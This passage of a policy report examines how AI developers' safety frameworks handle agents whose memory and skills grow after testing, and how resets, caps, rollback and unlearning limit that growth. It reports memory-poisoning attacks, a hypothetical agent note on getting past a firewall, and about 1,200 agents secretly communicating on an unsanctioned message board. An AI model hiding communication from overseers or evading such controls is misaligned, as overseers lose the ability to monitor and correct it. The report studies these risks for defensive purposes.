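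OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, even if nothing has gone wrong. It doesn't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update
- the company plans to release a more capable model within a month
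- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's own criteria

The first exemption is the main weakness for agents with memory, because a cold-start test would give roughly the old score. The framework doesn't mention warm-start tests. The wording about uses and integrations is broad enough to cover a new memory feature, but it applies only if someone notices that the risk has risen.

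### Anthropic's old rule and its replacement

Anthropic used to have a numerical rule for re-testing. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both computation and training efficiency increases it fourfold.

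The interval between evaluations had been three months. Anthropic (2026) says in its history of the policy that it finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation, and that it then extended the interval to avoid rushed work. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, because its techniques could not predict with confidence how much room a model had left. The margin needed to support a claim that a model lacks an ability was therefore already hard to quantify, even without an allowance for memory.

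The template in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has the same two triggers for a re-test, fourfold growth in compute and the passage of six months. It includes the six-month trigger to monitor improved post-training enhancements. It cites Davidson and colleagues, whose estimates imply that a single add-on could improve a model more than fourfold growth in compute would. The six-month trigger is crude, but it is the only one of the two that would catch such a gain, because it applies even when nobody retrains the model.

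Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Under earlier versions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no compute multiple. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report gives the models' evaluation results and safeguards, along with an overall judgement of the risk.

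Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company then has 30 days to publish.

The new policy is better for inability claims in one way, because models already in use are reviewed at regular intervals, even if they haven't changed. But the company has to report evaluations for each model, not necessarily run them again, and the policy doesn't name memory, skills or new harnesses as reasons to re-test. An old model wouldn't prompt an extra analysis even if its users' agents had learned a great deal, because it isn't newly released.

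When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keep following that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. This could help when agents change after testing. If Anthropic listed a limit on agents' memory as a safeguard and later dropped the limit, it would have to disclose that.

The reports' coverage date can also be up to 30 days before publication, so the latest information could be seven months old by the time the next report appears. The cloud-server agent could get through more than three 60-day claims in that time. The August 2026 report covers models as of 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In that report, Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment, which include the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale but not the abilities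 that agents gain through use.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

As written, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers the widest range of changes. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. Examples include an agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do and an incremental update with unexpectedly large gains. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it or "significant new features", also counts if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

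A new harness or the launch of a memory feature could meet this description. But OpenAI would assess the feature at launch, when every customer's memory is empty, and nothing an agent writes to memory afterward is a new deployment. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, which could cover better ways of using memory but not the contents of a particular agent's memory.

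Small weight updates could also escape testing. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its "High" threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. A developer that updates weights every few hours could apply this exemption each time and never assess the combined gain. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases and could still ask for a test.

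The framework may change. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, because "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was judging the model together with tools, which is closer to how people use it. OpenAI could also no longer argue that Astra lacked abilities at that level, so the case for release had to rest on safeguards.

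Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.0, as quoted by METR, defines these as levels at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The word "systems" could cover an agent together with its stored state. But the company sets each level as the minimal set of capabilities a *model* needs to cause the harm, so it is unclear whether abilities stored in a notes folder count. The same ambiguity arose when outside reviewers couldn't tell whether the company's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro covered long-term memory.

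### Who has to re-test an agent whose memory has grown?

| Text | What it applies to | What prompts a new assessment | Do growing notes or skills count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Plausibly, if the use is high-risk |
| FDA change control plans | The device | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Only if the plan can set limits for them |
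| OpenAI's framework for the EU code | The model | Material changes in ability, use or integration; serious incidents; a six-monthly check | Only if the company notices a change in risk |
| Anthropic's policy | The model | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable model | Not named |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Each new or updated deployment | New agents, significant new features, unexpected gains | The launch of a memory feature may count, but not later growth |

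The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. Its duties about severe misuse fall mostly on the model's developer, while its rules about systems that keep learning fall on providers of high-risk systems. Stored state, such as memory and skill libraries, is part of the system, but the Act mostly handles the dangers that inability claims concern through its rules for models.

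Often one company builds an agent on another company's model. Suppose the cloud-server agent is built this way. The model's developer must assess severe risks, but the customers' notes may be stored on servers it can't see. The agent's maker can read the notes, but its product probably isn't high-risk, and it has no duties for the underlying model if it hasn't changed the weights. If the agent's score on the hacking exercises rises from 20 to 39 per cent because of its notes, it isn't clear that either company has to run those exercises again.

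California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't obviously fill the gap. The part that METR quotes requires large developers to publish a framework for their "frontier models", including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. A developer could add tests with aged memories to that framework, or to the six-monthly check under the EU code. The agent's maker would then have to supply realistic memories for the tests. It could do so under a contract with the model's developer, even where no law requires it.

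## How far can resets, retention limits and rollback limit accumulated ability?

If nobody has to re-test an agent whose notes have grown, its developer can instead limit the growth to keep the deployed agent close to the one that testers examined. Developers have several ways to do this, and each has gaps.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reset: clearing memory after each session or a set number of attempts | How much experience builds up before the agent starts again | Anything the agent learns between resets |
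| Expiry dates | The age of each note | Old lessons that the agent copies into newer notes |
| Size cap | The number or length of notes | Short notes that make a large difference |
| Read-only store | What the agent can add | What people put in the store |
| Reviewed store, where a person or program approves each note | Notes that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Notes that are harmless separately but not together |
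| Separate store for each user | The spread of a lesson from one user's agent to others | What one user's agent learns over a long time |
| Version history with rollback | How long a bad change lasts after someone finds it | The time before anyone finds it |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | How long an unwanted weight update lasts after someone finds it | The time before anyone finds it |

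Rollback works only after someone notices a problem, so it can shorten the time an agent spends above a danger threshold but can't support a claim that the agent will stay below it. Resets, expiry dates and caps take effect whether or not anyone notices a problem.

A regular reset can also renew a time-limited claim. The tests on the cloud-server agent covered memories up to 60 days old. If the company empties every customer's memory on day 60, the same evidence covers the next 60 days. Emptying it every 30 days would leave a margin of 8 points below the danger threshold instead of 4. This works only if the reset returns the agent to its tested state.

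### Controls that two vendors offer

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service includes several of these controls. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every session starts with a fresh context, and memory carries over only if the customer attaches a memory store when the session begins. A session can have up to eight stores. By default, the agent can read and write to each store, but the customer can make any of them read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. Anthropic recommends small, single-purpose stores, such as one per user.

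Each store holds at most 10,000 memories. When it is full, the agent can't create new ones, but it can still edit those it has, so it can keep learning. Anthropic also suggests attaching a new store when an old one has grown too large and keeping the old one read-only. The cap helps companies keep their stores tidy but does little to limit ability.

The service saves a version of a memory at every change. To roll back, the company retrieves the version it wants and writes that text back. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and recent versions of a live memory for longer. Deleting a memory doesn't delete its versions, so a company that wants the text gone has to redact them too. Redaction removes the content but keeps the record of who changed what.

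Google Cloud sells a similar service, Memory Bank. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* explains that the service keeps each identity's memories separate and can delete them automatically after a set time. According to *Memory revisions*, also from Google Cloud, the service's version history has a rollback command and lasts 365 days by default. After someone deletes a memory, its history remains available for only 48 hours, and customers can turn version history off.

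Both services roll back one memory at a time, which is awkward for a store with thousands of them. The length of the history also limits rollback. Suppose the cloud-server company finds on day 40 that a customer's agent scores too high, and wants to restore its memory to day 5. Anthropic's history covers 30 days, so some of the versions it needs may be gone unless the company exported them, and emptying the store may be the only safe choice. The company building the agent chooses these settings, so a model developer can't assume in its own claim that every customer uses them.

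### Resets and repeated attempts

The invented agent whose chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises by 3 points per failure shows how much a reset can do. A reset returns the chance to 5 per cent. With a reset after every third attempt, the agent fails a group of three attempts with probability 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.89, or about 0.778. Ten attempts make three such groups and one fresh attempt, so the chance of at least one success is

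1 − 0.778³ × 0.95 ≈ 55 per cent

| When the developer clears the memory | Success within ten attempts | Attempts needed for an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 10 |
| After every third attempt | 55% | 26 |
| After every attempt | 40% | 41 |

The last column shows why resets also need a limit on attempts. A reset keeps a failed attempt from making the next one more likely to work, but an attacker with enough time can make up for this by trying more times. Clearing the agent's memory between sessions also makes no difference if it can make all ten attempts in one session.

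Resets help most when the agent can't succeed without learning. Suppose its chance of success starts at zero and rises by 3 points after each failure. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 78 per cent with no resets, 24 per cent with a reset after every third attempt, and zero with a reset after every attempt.

Resets make an agent more likely to succeed if its memory misleads it. If the first failure lowers its chance of success per attempt from 5 to 2 per cent, a reset after every attempt raises its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 21 to 40 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent is always less capable without its memory.

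### What a reset leaves behind

Clearing an agent's persistent memory doesn't clear all its stored state. While maintaining a customer's servers, the cloud-server agent may save a script in the customer's project folder and describe the network in a document, and the next session can open both after the reset. In Claude Managed Agents, transcripts of past sessions also remain until someone deletes them. An agent that can read old records may not need its notes, since in experiments by Guan and colleagues, agents gained as much from history alone as from history with skills.

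Users may also keep copies of an agent's notes. A customer who has spent two months teaching an agent about their network has good reason to export the notes before they expire and load them into a new store. Anthropic's service supports both steps for ordinary purposes. A malicious user could do the same, and Anthropic would see a new store that already held two months of experience.

Agents may also pass information through channels that nobody planned for. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Clearing each agent's own memory would leave such a board intact for later agents to find.

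If the developer also trains the model on live use, a lesson may have reached the model's weights before the reset. Clearing the agent's notes on Friday does not undo a Thursday weight update that was trained on the same sessions.

### Why deleting one note may not remove the lesson

A developer may prefer to delete only the notes that cause concern. This is hard because agents write new notes from old ones, so the content of a deleted note can remain in others. In one test of a memory system described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

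In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could still produce information after it was deleted. They gave an agent a secret code, had the system summarise its records, and then deleted the message that contained the code. When asked for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B still gave it in about two-thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never seen the code never produced it. In another experiment, three small models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases when only its separate parts and a public rule for joining them remained.

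Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message stopped the leaks. But this relied on a complete record of which summaries came from which messages, which the benchmark was designed to keep. Memory systems in common use do much worse. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six of them, including Mem0, and between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items stayed usable.

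These experiments mostly concern private or outdated facts, but a method could also survive the deletion of its original record. If the cloud-server agent saves a note on how to get past a firewall and later builds a skill from it, deleting the note does not remove the skill.

A full reset avoids the need to trace each lesson, but it may do more than necessary. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested a more limited approach on agents partway through a task. Deleting the stored record had no effect, because the information survived in the agent's summary, plan and cache. Replaying only the affected steps removed the information as completely as a full reset, while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

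### What the limits cost

Resetting an agent gives up the gains its experience would have brought, which may be large in commercial use. Rakuten's testimonial in Anthropic's announcement reports fewer errors and 27 per cent lower cost. A company with results like these will be reluctant to clear its agents' memory every night.

Size caps can reduce performance much less. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an agent running on GPT-5 mini build up memory over 100 simulated household tasks, then tested it on 50 new ones. It solved 39 without memory, 47 with all 100 records, and 48 or 49 with a cap of 50 records, depending on the rule for choosing what to drop. The differences between the capped and uncapped versions could easily be due to chance. If a cap saves storage without reducing performance, it is useful to a company but doesn't help support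 a claim that the agent lacks an ability, because the agent keeps what it gained from memory.

The rule for dropping records can also affect safety. One of Reddy's rules favours records of successes and frequently used methods and discards records of failures first, but warnings often come from failures. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent whose memories are selected purely for task performance will gradually lose the safety-critical ones.

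The timing of deletion also affects how much it hurts performance. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), researchers deleted material from coding agents' contexts during a task. The number of tasks the agents solved fell significantly in 5 of 42 comparisons when they had a chance to see the material first, and in 19 when it disappeared immediately.

Resets could also restore some caution, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether emptying the memory would do so. The seven models they made less cautious with harmless experience never recovered on their own, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps, so waiting seems unlikely to help. An agent that kept only recent messages was the safer design in tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. They expect it to be less useful, but they measured only violations.

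Few experiments have measured both safety and ability after cleaning an agent's memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one, a test of a system that looks for notes planted by an attacker. The system slightly disturbs the stored embedding of every note and lowers the ranking of those that respond abnormally, while notes that have proved useful regain their place. On an agent that answers questions about medical records, this cut the success rate of one kind of attack by more than 95 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions was up to 25 per cent higher than the undefended agent's.

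That result is encouraging for planted notes, but it doesn't carry over easily to claims that an agent lacks an ability. A true note about a weakness in a customer's network, learned through honest work, would look normal and be useful, so a system that protects useful notes would probably keep it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *MemSecBench*. After an agent had stored a malicious instruction, they asked it to repair its memory, and counted the repair as a success only if the instruction was gone or harmless and every required good note remained. Across 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, 56.1 per cent of repairs succeeded. They did not check how well the agents worked after the repair.

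Checking notes before the agent saves them may work better than removing bad ones later. The method in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tries to prove each proposed update wrong, typically with 20 to 40 calls to a verifier. Its best settings improved performance by roughly 9 to 12 per cent and kept the harmful update rate between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. At those rates, 200 updates would include between five and nine harmful ones. Like other checks of this kind, it could still approve an update that makes the agent better at something dangerous.

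### Undoing a lesson in the weights

Suppose a model has gone through ten weight updates, and the third taught it to exploit a flaw. The developer saved the exact change that the third update made to every weight, and now subtracts it. The training program calculated updates four to ten from weights that already included the third, so the subtraction does not produce the model that would have existed without that update. Subtracting the update may leave part of the ability in place and damage other skills that use the same weights.

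Developers can instead train the model to forget the lesson, which researchers call unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ToolDelete, a method that removes a model's skill with chosen tools while preserving its other skills. The developer must know exactly what to remove. Information can also survive in a form that influences decisions but can't be read directly, or in summaries and skills from which the agent can reconstruct it.

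A little more training might bring back a skill removed by unlearning, so the developer would have to repeat the whole elicitation effort for that skill to check whether the unlearning worked.

Restoring a checkpoint is less precise but more reliable, provided the developer saved it before the model learned the ability. This brings back the exact old weights, so earlier tests of them apply again. But at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a developer who discovers a problem after ten days would lose up to 48 updates. The developer could retrain the old version on the later data, leaving out the harmful part, if it kept the data and can identify that part.

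A middle course is to confine new learning to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can detach from a frozen main model. Removing the adapter removes everything it learned and leaves the main model unchanged. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents, developers do not yet routinely keep the records needed to roll back adapters reliably in deployment.

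If a developer restores old weights but keeps notes written by a newer version of the model, the older version may follow instructions that it could not have worked out itself. In the notation of the first section, the system would be (W(0), H(t), M(t)), a combination that nobody has tested. The developer therefore has to return the weights, harness and stored state to the same date. It can do this only for copies it controls. If it published the newer weights, people who downloaded them can keep using them.
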